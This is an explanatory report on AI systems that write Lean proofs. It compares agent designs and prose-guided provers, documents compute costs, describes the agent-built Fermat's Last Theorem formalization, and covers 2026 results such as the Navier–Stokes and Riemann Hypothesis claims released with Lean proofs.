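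*LEAP* tested how much revision helps, using the easier half of Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems that experts translated into Lean. Each model either made 128 separate attempts or wrote one proof and revised it up to 20 times:

| Model | 128 separate attempts | One attempt, up to 20 revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 3 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

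Gemini solved nearly twice as many problems with about a sixth as many drafts, so the error messages clearly helped. Goedel-Prover-V2's result is harder to interpret because it solved one fewer problem with less than half as many drafts. The feedback may have helped somewhat, but not enough to make up for having fewer drafts.

Whole-proof provers also learn from Lean during training. In reinforcement learning, Pythagoras-Prover attempts each problem eight times and gets a reward for each proof that Lean accepts and that matches the statement. The training keeps only problems on which one to five attempts succeed, because the model learns little from problems it always or never solves. Leang, Zhao and colleagues found that this stage added only modest gains to a model that had already trained on about 800,000 Lean-checked examples.

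Many of those examples included written reasoning before the Lean proof. Leang, Zhao and colleagues removed the reasoning only from examples that would otherwise exceed the model's 8,192-token training limit, because removing it from every example made the prover worse. Written reasoning therefore seems to help even when the goal is only to produce Lean.

### A prose plan and formal lemmas

Hilbert, a 2025 system from Apple, uses a general-purpose model to reason in prose and break the theorem into smaller goals, which a specialised prover then tries to prove in Lean. If a goal is still too hard, Hilbert can break it down again. In LEAP's tests of Hilbert, the specialised prover was Goedel-Prover-V2.

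LEAP uses a general-purpose model, usually Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write both prose proofs and Lean code. Given a theorem stated in Lean, the model first writes a prose proof. It then translates this proof into Lean, searches for useful Mathlib theorems and revises the code when Lean reports errors. If this doesn't produce a complete proof, the model writes a prose plan that reduces the theorem to lemmas and turns the plan into a Lean sketch.

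Here is what a sketch could look like for a simple theorem, that the product of three consecutive integers is divisible by 6:

```lean
import Mathlib

lemma two_divides (n : ℤ) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  sorry

lemma three_divides (n : ℤ) : 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  sorry

theorem six_divides (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  have h2 := two_divides n
  have h3 := three_divides n
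  omega
```

Lean accepts this file with a warning about each `sorry`. The theorem at the bottom has no `sorry` of its own, so proving the two lemmas would complete its proof. LEAP treats each lemma as a new goal and repeats the process, starting with a prose proof.

LEAP stores its goals and plans in a graph. To prove a goal, it needs only one plan to succeed, which requires proving every lemma in that plan. In the example, if the first plan failed, LEAP could switch to another, such as checking each of the six possible remainders when n is divided by 6. When two plans need the same lemma, LEAP proves it only once.

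Lean can check that a sketch is valid but not that it's useful. A sketch could reduce `six_divides` to a lemma with the same statement, and Lean would accept it. To prevent this, a language model reviews each sketch and rejects it unless the lemmas look relevant and easier than the original goal.

LEAP solved Problem A5 from the 2025 Putnam within two runs with the reviewer and failed in all eight runs without it. In one failed run, the system kept expanding definitions and folding them back up, returning each time to the goal it had started from, until the budget ran out. This is only one problem, but the loop is visible in the record of the run, which makes it a convincing explanation for the failure.

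*LEAP* also tested a version that couldn't share lemmas between plans:

| System | Easier half of Lean-IMO-Bench | Harder half |
|---|---|---|
| Hilbert | 11 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| LEAP without shared lemmas | 22 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| LEAP | 25 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

Sharing lemmas helped more on the harder problems. LEAP easily beat Hilbert even without lemma sharing, although both used Gemini 3.1 Pro for prose reasoning. They differ in several other ways, including which model writes the Lean, so the table can't show which difference mattered most.

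None of these tests removes the prose step from LEAP, so they don't measure how much it contributes. The closest evidence is a test of Gemini without LEAP. When Gemini made 128 separate attempts at each problem, it solved six of the easier problems and one of the harder ones. Giving it a correct prose proof of every problem didn't change either number. Gemini couldn't turn even a complete, correct argument into a long Lean proof in one go.

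### General-purpose coding agents

LEAP follows a fixed procedure, whereas a coding agent decides what to do next. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) connects Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent made for ordinary programming, to a set of mathematical tools. The agent can look at the current goal, run Lean code, try several tactics at the same point in a proof and search for theorems. It can write a whole proof at once or go tactic by tactic, depending on what seems to be working.

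Two of the tools produce prose. One asks another language model for advice when the agent is stuck. The other, called the informal prover, uses one copy of Gemini 3 Pro to write a full solution and another to check it three times. If any check finds an error, the first copy gets the criticism and tries again, for up to 20 rounds.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested the agent with and without the informal prover on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam:

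| Version | Problems proved in Lean |
|---|---|
| Without the informal prover | 4 |
| With the informal prover | 11 |
| With the informal prover and subagents | 12 |

This is the most direct evidence that prose planning helps a Lean prover. But the informal prover also adds a second strong model, Gemini, so some of the gain may come from Gemini's mathematical ability. Having Claude write and check its own prose solutions would separate the two effects.

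Liu, Zhou and colleagues also compared having the informal prover revise its solution with having it write a new one each time. On Problem B4, the agent finished the Lean proof within five rounds with revision, but did not finish within ten with independent solutions.

On Problem A5, the agent kept getting stuck on one lemma, apparently because its record of earlier work had grown so long that it stopped following instructions well. Liu, Zhou and colleagues gave the lemma to a subagent with an empty record. GPT-5.2 wrote a prose hint, the subagent tried to formalize it, and the two steps repeated until Lean accepted the proof.

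LEAP's developers compared the two designs with the same models, which helps show whether a fixed procedure is better than letting the agent choose:

| Models | Numina-Lean-Agent, easier half | LEAP, easier half |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro only | 13 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with Gemini 3.1 Pro to consult | 23 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

LEAP's procedure led to 12 more solved problems with Gemini alone, but only four more with Claude in charge. A model that can organize a long task on its own apparently needs less outside structure, so the advantage of systems like LEAP may shrink as models improve. The evidence is limited, though, because LEAP's developers adapted Numina-Lean-Agent to Gemini themselves and ran LEAP with Claude only once.

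Tools for working in prose have since become common in this kind of system, including the agents that Cao and colleagues tested. Systems under the AlphaProof name have also moved towards using prose. *LEAP* describes AlphaProof Nexus, a 2026 system, as using general-purpose models for informal reasoning and specialised ones for the Lean steps, and it describes Aristotle and Seed-Prover 1.5 the same way.

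### Why prose guidance once seemed to hurt

Yu, Peng and colleagues (May 2025), however, concluded in *Formal MATH* that human-written prose solutions add noise for a Lean prover. They tested two versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 on 425 problems, mostly at high-school level, with 3,200 attempts per problem. The models worked in three setups: writing only Lean, adding their own reasoning as comments in the code, or adding those comments when also given a prose solution.

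| Version | Lean only | With own reasoning | With own reasoning and a supplied solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 47.0% | 50.6% | 49.2% |
| Further reinforcement learning | 49.8% | 51.7% | 51.2% |

Both versions did worst with no prose. They did better with supplied solutions, but better still when they reasoned in prose themselves, by about six problems for one version and two for the other. Like the later results, these suggest that reasoning in prose helps a prover, though they raise doubts about giving it someone else's solution.

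Yu and colleagues explain the drop with an example that has a different problem. The theorem states that x³ + y⁴ = 7 has no integer solutions. The prose solution looks at remainders after division by 7 and claims that the two sides can never match. They call this argument correct but too brief, because it skips the individual cases that Lean needs.

The argument is wrong. If x and y are both 0, the left side is 0, which leaves the same remainder as 7 when divided by 7. So remainders after division by 7 can't rule out a solution to the equation, however much detail the model adds. Without the supplied solution, the model divided by 13 instead, where the argument does work, and Lean accepted the proof.

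One bad example shows why later systems check their prose solutions before relying on them, though it doesn't show that the other supplied solutions were bad. Numina-Lean-Agent's informal prover requires a solution to pass three checks in a row. Liu, Yin and colleagues let their prose model review and correct its solution up to 30 times before putting its answer into the Lean statement, because a wrong answer usually leaves the prover with a false theorem.

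The models given the prose have also changed. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 was an early specialised prover, like the ones that did worse with Yuan and colleagues' hints. A general-purpose model is better at following an unfamiliar argument and filling in its gaps.

Probably the biggest change is that an agentic prover can rewrite the prose proof after a failed attempt. Yu and colleagues' provers had to turn a fixed solution into a complete proof without any feedback, and under those conditions even Gemini 3.1 Pro did not benefit from correct prose proofs. When Numina-Lean-Agent formalizes a long argument, it starts from a plan of definitions and lemmas. If a lemma fails in Lean, the agent may find that the prose step behind it was wrong, vague or too large, and it then changes the plan before returning to the code.

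### Prose and Lean in the same system

In these systems, the model finds an argument in prose, tries to express it in Lean, and returns to the prose when Lean exposes a problem. The formal-informal gap in such a system mostly measures how many prose arguments it fails to express in Lean. Better prose reasoning should raise the Lean score too, as long as the system can convert the extra arguments.

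AlphaProof reached a high level by searching over tactics alone, so prose isn't strictly necessary. But it needed 80 million training problems and days of additional training on each IMO problem it solved. General-purpose models have already learned much mathematics from prose, and a system like LEAP can use this knowledge without special training in Lean.

It therefore matters to developers whether a rule covers only the final proof or also the reasoning that leads to it. A rule covering only the proof would let the system keep planning in prose. If the reasoning also had to be in Lean, a system like Numina-Lean-Agent would lose the tool that raised the number of Putnam problems it solved from four to 11.

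## What a formal proof costs in compute, time and length

All this drafting and revising takes compute, so a Lean prover could match a prose model's score and still use far more of it. Producing a formal proof requires finding the argument, writing it in Lean, compiling and checking the code, and auditing the statement to make sure it matches what its author meant. A prose proof also needs an argument and careful checking, but writing it takes little work because the author can leave so much out.

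Developers usually publish one figure for the whole process. A system like Numina-Lean-Agent switches between prose and Lean as it works, so its total doesn't separate the work of finding the argument from the work of formalizing it.

### Published costs per problem

The table below collects published figures. The times and token counts for the 2025 Putnam are averages of the per-problem figures in *LEAP*. ByteDance gave Seed-Prover 1.5's budget only in chip time, so the dollar figure is an estimate from *Beyond the Library* (2026) at April 2026 prices. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) is about proving software correct. The last row is a research result, a new lower bound that Anthropic says Claude found while working on the Riemann zeta function.

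| System | Date | Format and task | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | 2024–25 | Lean, past IMO and Putnam problems | Up to 500 TPU days on average |
| AxiomProver | December 2025 | Lean, Putnam 2025 | 8.8 million tokens, 224 minutes |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | Lean, PutnamBench | 10 days on an Nvidia H20 chip, or about $168 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | January 2026 | Lean, Putnam 2025 | Budget of $50 to $1,000, 324 minutes; tokens undisclosed |
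| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2026 | Lean, FormalProofBench | $1.34 |
| LEAP | June 2026 | Lean, Putnam 2025 | 2.3 million tokens, 69 minutes |
| Aleph | December 2025 to August 2026 | Lean, PutnamBench | $54, later about $74 |
| VeriContest agents | October 2026 | Lean, software correctness | About $1 and 3 minutes (medians) |
| OpenAI's model, Gemini Deep Think | July 2025 | Prose, IMO | Undisclosed; 9 hours for six problems |
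| dots-note-3.0 | July 2026 | Probably prose, IMO | Undisclosed |
| Claude, research version | 2026 | Published as a paper, one new result | 31 million output tokens |

These figures can't show how many times more compute a Lean proof takes than a prose proof, because the companies with the best contest results in prose haven't disclosed how much they used. The contest's nine-hour limit doesn't help much, since a company can run any number of machines in that time.

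An average can also understate the cost of a successful proof. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about a third of FormalProofBench at an average cost of $1.34, so if that average includes the failures, each accepted proof cost about $4.

A few hard problems can take most of the money. Liu and colleagues gave Numina-Lean-Agent about $50 for each of ten Putnam problems, $300 for B6 and $1,000 for A5. The two hard problems accounted for $1,300 of the $1,800 budget. A5 alone took 34 of the agent's 65 hours, and its proof fills 3,263 of the 10,598 lines of Lean.

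Running time is a poor measure of how much compute a proof takes. AxiomProver used about 249,000 tokens in 112 minutes on Problem B4, but 2.9 million in 43 minutes on B3. Some of the time may be spent waiting for Lean or for access to a model. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026), a team of Claude agents worked on the same contest for about three days, including pauses when they hit usage limits.

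### Where the money goes

Much of the money goes on failed attempts. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to stop such attempts early. After each failed proof, it estimates the cost of another attempt and the chance that it will work. It then either keeps going or drops the current plan and breaks the theorem into different lemmas. Compared with taking a fixed number of steps, this cut the average cost on part of PutnamBench by 28.9% without lowering the score.

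Using the wrong scaffold can waste money. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) tested the Hilbert scaffold on software problems that define their own terms at the top of the file. Hilbert ignores those definitions when it splits a theorem into smaller goals. It failed within a $5 budget on problems that ordinary coding agents proved for less than $0.50 each.

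Providers charge for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, though at a lower rate. *SorryDB* (2026) tested models on unfinished proofs from real Lean projects. Claude Opus 4.5 read 135 million tokens and wrote 17 million, for a total of $1,101. At that model's list prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, reading made up 61% of the bill.

Giving a model access to Lean can save money even though it increases the number of input tokens. On the same benchmark, an agentic version of Gemini 3 Flash used over three times as many input tokens as the basic version but 60% fewer output tokens, and it cost about half as much ($967 instead of $1,989).

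Compiling one short proof to check it takes little compute, but checking millions takes a lot. Leang and colleagues describe this checking as the most resource-intensive part of making training data for Pythagoras-Prover, so they skipped the Lean check for a large set of machine-made examples. When they later checked a random 2,000 of these, 87.8% passed.

### Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem

The best evidence on the cost of writing an existing proof in Lean comes from Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n greater than 2). Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, Claude formalized a simplified version of that proof, along with the large body of earlier mathematics it depends on.

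Dozens of Claude agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. Anthropic's longer account, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, reports that people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics, and their only Lean was the one-line statement of the theorem. The proof has about 13 million lines and 29,511 theorems, plus about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside the proof files. On releasing it in September 2026, Anthropic called it the largest Lean proof ever constructed.

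The agents used about six billion output tokens:

6,000,000,000 / 29,511 ≈ 203,000 tokens per theorem

6,000,000,000 / 13,000,000 ≈ 460 tokens per line

A typical line of Lean takes at most a few dozen tokens to write, so most of the 460 tokens must have been used for reasoning, planning, reviewing and failed drafts. Some of that reasoning was new mathematical work, because the agents sometimes had to find their own route when a step in the literature was hard to express in Lean. So even this project doesn't fully isolate the compute needed to write a known proof in Lean.

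Anthropic used an internal model that it describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* applies Fable 5.1's list price of $50 per million output tokens and gets a cost of $300,000, or about $10 per theorem. This figure is only an illustration, since Anthropic hasn't published its costs and presumably pays less than the list price to run its own model.

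The $300,000 also leaves out the cost of everything the agents read, as a commenter pointed out in a Hacker News discussion started by jlebar (2026). If reading made up 61% of the bill, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 on SorryDB, the total would be about $775,000. The true share could be quite different, because agents constantly reread their earlier work but providers charge much less for text that a model has recently processed.

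### The failed attempts and Prove2Me

Claude's first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated one another's work, according to *Prove2Me* (2026) from DAPLab, the Columbia University lab whose platform the agents later used.

Excluding generated boilerplate, code from these attempts makes up about 7% of the final proof, or roughly 735,000 lines. The agents had presumably written this code before the 11 days began. The six billion tokens seem to cover only the successful run, so the whole effort used more.

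The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform for dividing a formalization among many agents. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* that dividing the work is difficult in an ordinary Lean project because when an agent changes one file, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it, even if the agent changed only a proof, not a theorem's statement. Agents also have to wait their turn to merge changes into the shared code.

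Prove2Me stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, and nobody can edit a statement after it is published. An agent can use a published statement before anyone has proved it. In the earlier sketch for `six_divides`, one agent could prove `two_divides` while another proved `three_divides`, and neither would need to compile the other's work. A shared graph shows which statements still need proofs. Each statement also has a prose description, so agents can search for results to reuse.

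According to Anthropic's account, the successful run had a new harness (the software that manages the agents) as well as a different platform, and it could reuse code from the failed attempts. This doesn't quite support The Next Web's conclusion that only the platform changed, but poor coordination was clearly a large part of the problem.

Agents also reviewed most statements before anyone tried to prove them. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only reasoned about. No agent had started on a proof yet, so the second review may have prevented a lot of wasted work.

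### What parallel agents save

Running agents in parallel saves time but not necessarily money. LEAP's times for the 12 Putnam problems add up to 822 minutes. If it ran all 12 at once, it would finish in the 122 minutes it needed for A5, but it would use the same number of tokens. Parallel agents can cost more if two of them prove the same lemma.

When one theorem depends on another, Prove2Me lets agents work on both at the same time. Two of the deepest parts of the Fermat proof remained incomplete until the last day, although agents had already proved nearly everything in them. When an agent proved the last open statement, both parts and the theorem were complete within the same minute.

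Adding agents doesn't speed up the human audit. Prove2Me limits the audit to a project's main theorem, its definitions and a list of important lemmas. To help people who can't read Lean, an agent that hasn't seen the original translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the translation with the original. The other lemmas don't need auditing because they matter only for proving the audited statements.

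Checking the final statement was unusually easy for Fermat's Last Theorem because Mathlib already contained a statement of it, and a program confirmed that Claude had proved that statement. For a new theorem in a field that Mathlib doesn't cover, people would have to check all the definitions behind the statement.

### Checking 13 million lines

Compiling the whole proof takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GiB of memory. Kevin Buzzard, whose own formalization of the theorem is still unfinished, found that this is nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib. Renting such a machine for six hours would probably cost less than $100, a tiny fraction of the cost of writing the proof.

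Prove2Me had checked each proof only against the statements it used, so Anthropic recompiled all 29,511 theorems and then built them as a single project. It also ran two outside checkers, including an independent version of the kernel written in another programming language. Separately, Buzzard checked for tricks by having an agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, then inspecting the roughly 100 lines it found.

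Wiles's original proof took far longer to check. Two months into the review of his first version, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles another year to repair.

A formal proof also needs maintenance as Lean changes. Moving this one from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 26% of the 29,511 proof files, and 19% needed individual repairs. A developer can avoid this work by staying on the old version, but newer projects then can't easily build on the proof.

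### Why the code is so long

The Fermat proof is more than five times as long as Mathlib. About 2.5 million of its lines are generated boilerplate, including settings that keep each proof's environment the same when other files change.

Much of the remaining length comes from duplication. Agents proved each theorem in isolation, which let them work in parallel but led them to copy what they needed into their own files. According to Claude's own assessment, which Anthropic published, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of code elsewhere in the project. One basic lemma appears in over 300 files. Removing the copies and the boilerplate would leave roughly 8 million lines, still more than three times the length of Mathlib.

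The code doesn't meet Mathlib's standards as it stands. Over 900 files exceed the 1,500-line limit, and Anthropic removed the comments before release. Many of the theorems are also too narrow, because Claude proved only the special cases it needed, while Mathlib is meant to contain general versions that other people can use.

Rewriting the code so that it can be added to Mathlib would take people a lot of time. The Next Web reports that the library already has around 3,000 open contributions and doesn't accept reviews by AI. A company that only needs to know whether a theorem is true can skip this work.

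### Buzzard's five-year project

Buzzard has a £1 million grant for a five-year formalization project that runs until September 2029. After Anthropic's announcement, he wondered on his blog whether the company had spent more than that in 11 days. The list-price estimate of $300,000 is about a quarter of his grant, and the rougher estimate of $775,000 is over half. With the failed attempts included, Anthropic's spending might be close to the size of the grant.

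The saving in money is much less clear than the saving in time, partly because the two projects have different aims. Buzzard promised only to reduce the theorem to results known by the 1980s, whereas Claude proved everything. But Buzzard also promised to add basic number theory to Mathlib and to write a guide that lets people explore the modern proof, and Anthropic's project did neither. Claude also adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier formalization of part of the theorem, so people had already paid for some of the work.

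### How fast costs have fallen

AlphaProof needed an average of 500 TPU days per problem to solve 56% of its Putnam set. By December 2025, Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved 86% of PutnamBench with 10 days of chip time per problem. The chips and the problem sets differ, but those differences can't explain all of the fiftyfold drop in chip time.

For longer projects, Chen and colleagues compare four formalizations on Prove2Me with an earlier one by a swarm of 30,000 agents. The table adds the Fermat proof at its list-price estimate and calculates the cost per line:

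| Project | Lines | Cost | Cents per line | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic combinatorics textbook (agent swarm) | 130,000 | $100,000 | 77 | 7 |
| Exact matrix completion, a paper | 81,000 | $600 | 0.7 | 16 |
| Sipser–Gács–Lautemann theorem | 55,000 | $400 | 0.7 | 8 |
| *Bandit Algorithms*, a textbook | 151,000 | $400 | 0.3 | 13 |
| *Introduction to Linear Optimization*, a textbook | 17,000 | $200 | 1.2 | 7 |
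| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | $300,000 | 2.3 | 11 |

The swarm paid for every token, while the four Prove2Me projects used consumer subscriptions at a flat $200 a month per person. Subscriptions can make the work look much cheaper than it is. *Beyond the Library* reports that its agent cost less than $5 per problem on a subscription but would have cost about $29 at normal token prices. If the same sixfold difference applied to *Bandit Algorithms*, it would have cost about 1.5 cents per line at token prices, still about a fiftieth of the swarm's cost per line.

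Chen and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the saving came from Prove2Me and how much from newer models. Measuring cost per line also makes repetitive code look cheap, which lowers the figure for the Fermat proof in particular.

Small models have improved too. With 32 attempts per problem, the 4-billion-parameter version of Pythagoras-Prover solved 86.1% of miniF2F, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 82.4% with about 167 times as many parameters. On VeriContest, a run that started with a cheaper model proved every theorem for a third of the original cost.

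These savings let people without a big computing budget produce some large formalizations. Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The work took three days, and a month of the three subscriptions would cost $600, at $200 each.

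## Research results released with Lean proofs

The Fermat and Vinogradov projects formalized theorems that mathematicians had already proved. When an AI system solves an open problem, nobody has checked the argument yet, and the system's developer must decide whether to publish it in prose, in Lean or in both. During 2026, the delay between a new prose proof and its Lean version fell from weeks to hours. In November, the most famous result of the year was released in Lean without a prose proof.

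### From weeks to hours

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The newsletter Understanding AI called this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

The Lean version came five weeks later. Kevin Buzzard, in a passage quoted in *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, writes that Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete formalization on 26 June. ChatGPT had worked on it for three weeks and produced 1.2 million lines of code. The formalization had to include hard theorems from class field theory, a part of number theory that Buzzard had not expected anyone to formalize so soon.

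By August, OpenAI was publishing informal and formal proofs together. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), the company released 249 pages on ten problems that had been open for at least a decade, with a Lean proof for each.

### Navier–Stokes in both formats

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can blow up, meaning that its speed at some point grows without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

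On 8 September OpenAI announced a 166-page proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. According to *Navier-Stokes*, an article on the weather site tempo.com, OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to find a blow-up. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and reached the Navier–Stokes result after about 88 hours.

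Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took 17 more hours, or 16% of the total time. Separate figures for the Lean stage are rare, but this one covers only time, and the Lean stage may have used more or fewer agents than the search. ERR's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* gives an estimate of at least $10 million for the project's computing and electricity. If spending per hour stayed the same, the Lean stage cost just under $2 million for each $10 million spent on the search.

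The 17 hours may not be the time a translation took, either. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one.

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run OpenAI's Lean proof, but few organisations could afford to repeat the search that produced it.

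### Lean as a time stamp

Hours before OpenAI's announcement, two competitors, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, released proofs of blow-up for several related equations, including Euler's, when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026) wrote that the two had spent weeks putting arguments with significant AI input into an acceptable form, and that outside events forced them to publish far earlier than planned.

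The researchers could publish early because they had Lean proofs. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) compares this use of Lean to a time stamp, since it lets people claim a theorem before they have explained it properly.

But Lean also delayed a fourth result by Buckmaster and Alpöge, on a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker viscosity. Buckmaster didn't release it because the Lean verification hadn't finished. In a race for priority, even a short delay could lose someone the credit. They waited out of caution, but a rule requiring Lean would impose the same delay on everyone.

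### OpenAI's October release

In October OpenAI published hundreds of results at once, and press counts of them differ by a factor of two. The company's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), covers 722 manuscripts. Understanding AI counts 706 results, Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that counts 377, and Bumiller's *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’* refers to over 350 findings.

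The Greek newspaper To Pontiki reports more than 700 papers on 372 open problems. The larger counts are therefore probably of papers and the smaller ones of problems or separate findings, with about two papers per problem. The remaining differences, 722 against 706 and 377 against 372, could come from later changes to the collection or from different ways of grouping related papers.

OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many of the manuscripts but not all, and it warned that the unformalized ones could contain errors. The press counts don't separate the two groups, so we can't use them to calculate what share of the manuscripts was formalized. Counting the Lean files wouldn't reliably establish that share either. Torres notes that, according to Buzzard, nobody had run the recommended checks on many of these results as of 12 November.

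Quanta reports that most of the results came from a single prompt, but the model's success rate depends on how many problems OpenAI tried. If the model solved 377 of 400 problems, it succeeded 94% of the time, but if it attempted 10,000, the rate was less than 4%. The success rate for the Lean proofs is also uncertain, because the release doesn't show how many formalizations were abandoned.

### What the Riemann Hypothesis claims

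The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, is another Millennium Prize Problem. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum converges when s is a complex number with real part greater than 1, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2.

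The location of the zeros controls how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the standard estimate, the logarithmic integral, gives about 78,628, or 130 too many. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to x is less than √x × ln x / (8π) whenever x is at least 2,657. At a million, this limits the error to about 550.

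Mathlib already had a formal version of the hypothesis, which is much shorter than any attempt to prove it:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

The definition states that any complex number `s` at which zeta is zero has real part 1/2, unless `s` is a trivial zero or 1.

### Alpöge's proof

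Earlier in the year, Claude was asked to resolve the hypothesis and failed, but the attempt produced a new result on the zeta function. Anthropic published that result in August as a paper with a Lean version, and we know about the failure only because the attempt produced something worth publishing.

The successful attempt took about six weeks. The timeline in Alpöge's note starts on 6 October with an OpenAI announcement related to mathematician Sergei Stepanov's work. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) dates the main breakthrough to 15 November and the proof of a more general version to the following day. On 20 November Alpöge published a four-page note and the Lean code.

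Stepanov had found a way to prove an analogous statement about equations over finite number systems. His method bounds the number of solutions by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counted with multiplicity. If it has a zero of multiplicity m at each of N solutions, then mN ≤ d, so N ≤ d/m. For example, if a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a tenfold zero at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions.

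This doesn't carry over directly to the ordinary primes, because mathematicians detect a multiple zero by differentiating the polynomial, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026), Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of imitating multiplicity through a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns a highly symmetric function associated with one group of symmetries into a function associated with another. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain has about √X lifts, or about 1,000 for primes up to a million.

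Alpöge started with two quite different ideas that were both present in a simplified setting, and he guided the work from there to the right analogous situation. In passages of his note reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says that Claude was far ahead of him by the end and that he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument. Unlike most of OpenAI's October results, this one involved an expert in number theory guiding the model for weeks.

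### Why there was no paper

Alpöge released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, packed in 14 compressed archives. Maier reports that volunteers counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. If Alpöge and Claude wrote most of this after the breakthrough on 15 November, it took them about five days. But they may well have formalized parts of the argument before then, so the work could have taken much longer.

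According to the note, the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, and many news reports repeated this as the reason for releasing only Lean. On 23 November Alpöge said that the number was a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes his later explanation that he didn't want a sloppy write-up attached to this problem and didn't think he could produce a readable one. It is unclear how much prose he and Claude had written.

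He also called the Lean code "full of garbage obviously", though he pointed out that it compiles. Some readers took his remarks as doubts about the proof. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议* reports that he rejected this reading and reminded them that the proof had already passed verification.

A prose proof as untidy as this Lean code would have been nearly worthless, because a referee would have given up on it. Lean's kernel can check untidy code, so Alpöge could publish a proof that he couldn't yet explain well. The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, which would normally be a good reason to distrust such a claim, but readers could check the proof in Lean rather than take the company's word for it.

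### A day of checking

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files and posted the results on a public page. According to times HeadTopics took from that page, an independent checker called nanoda accepted the proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and another called con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. A third, lean4lean, hit a limit on the number of steps in five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

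These times are for checking a finished proof already exported from Lean, so they exclude compiling. Other runs were much slower. Maier lists several that take many hours and were still going on the morning of 22 November, including two that run the full export through Lean's own kernel. Lean's checker had already accepted every file separately.

In a joint statement quoted by Mint (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 21 November. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

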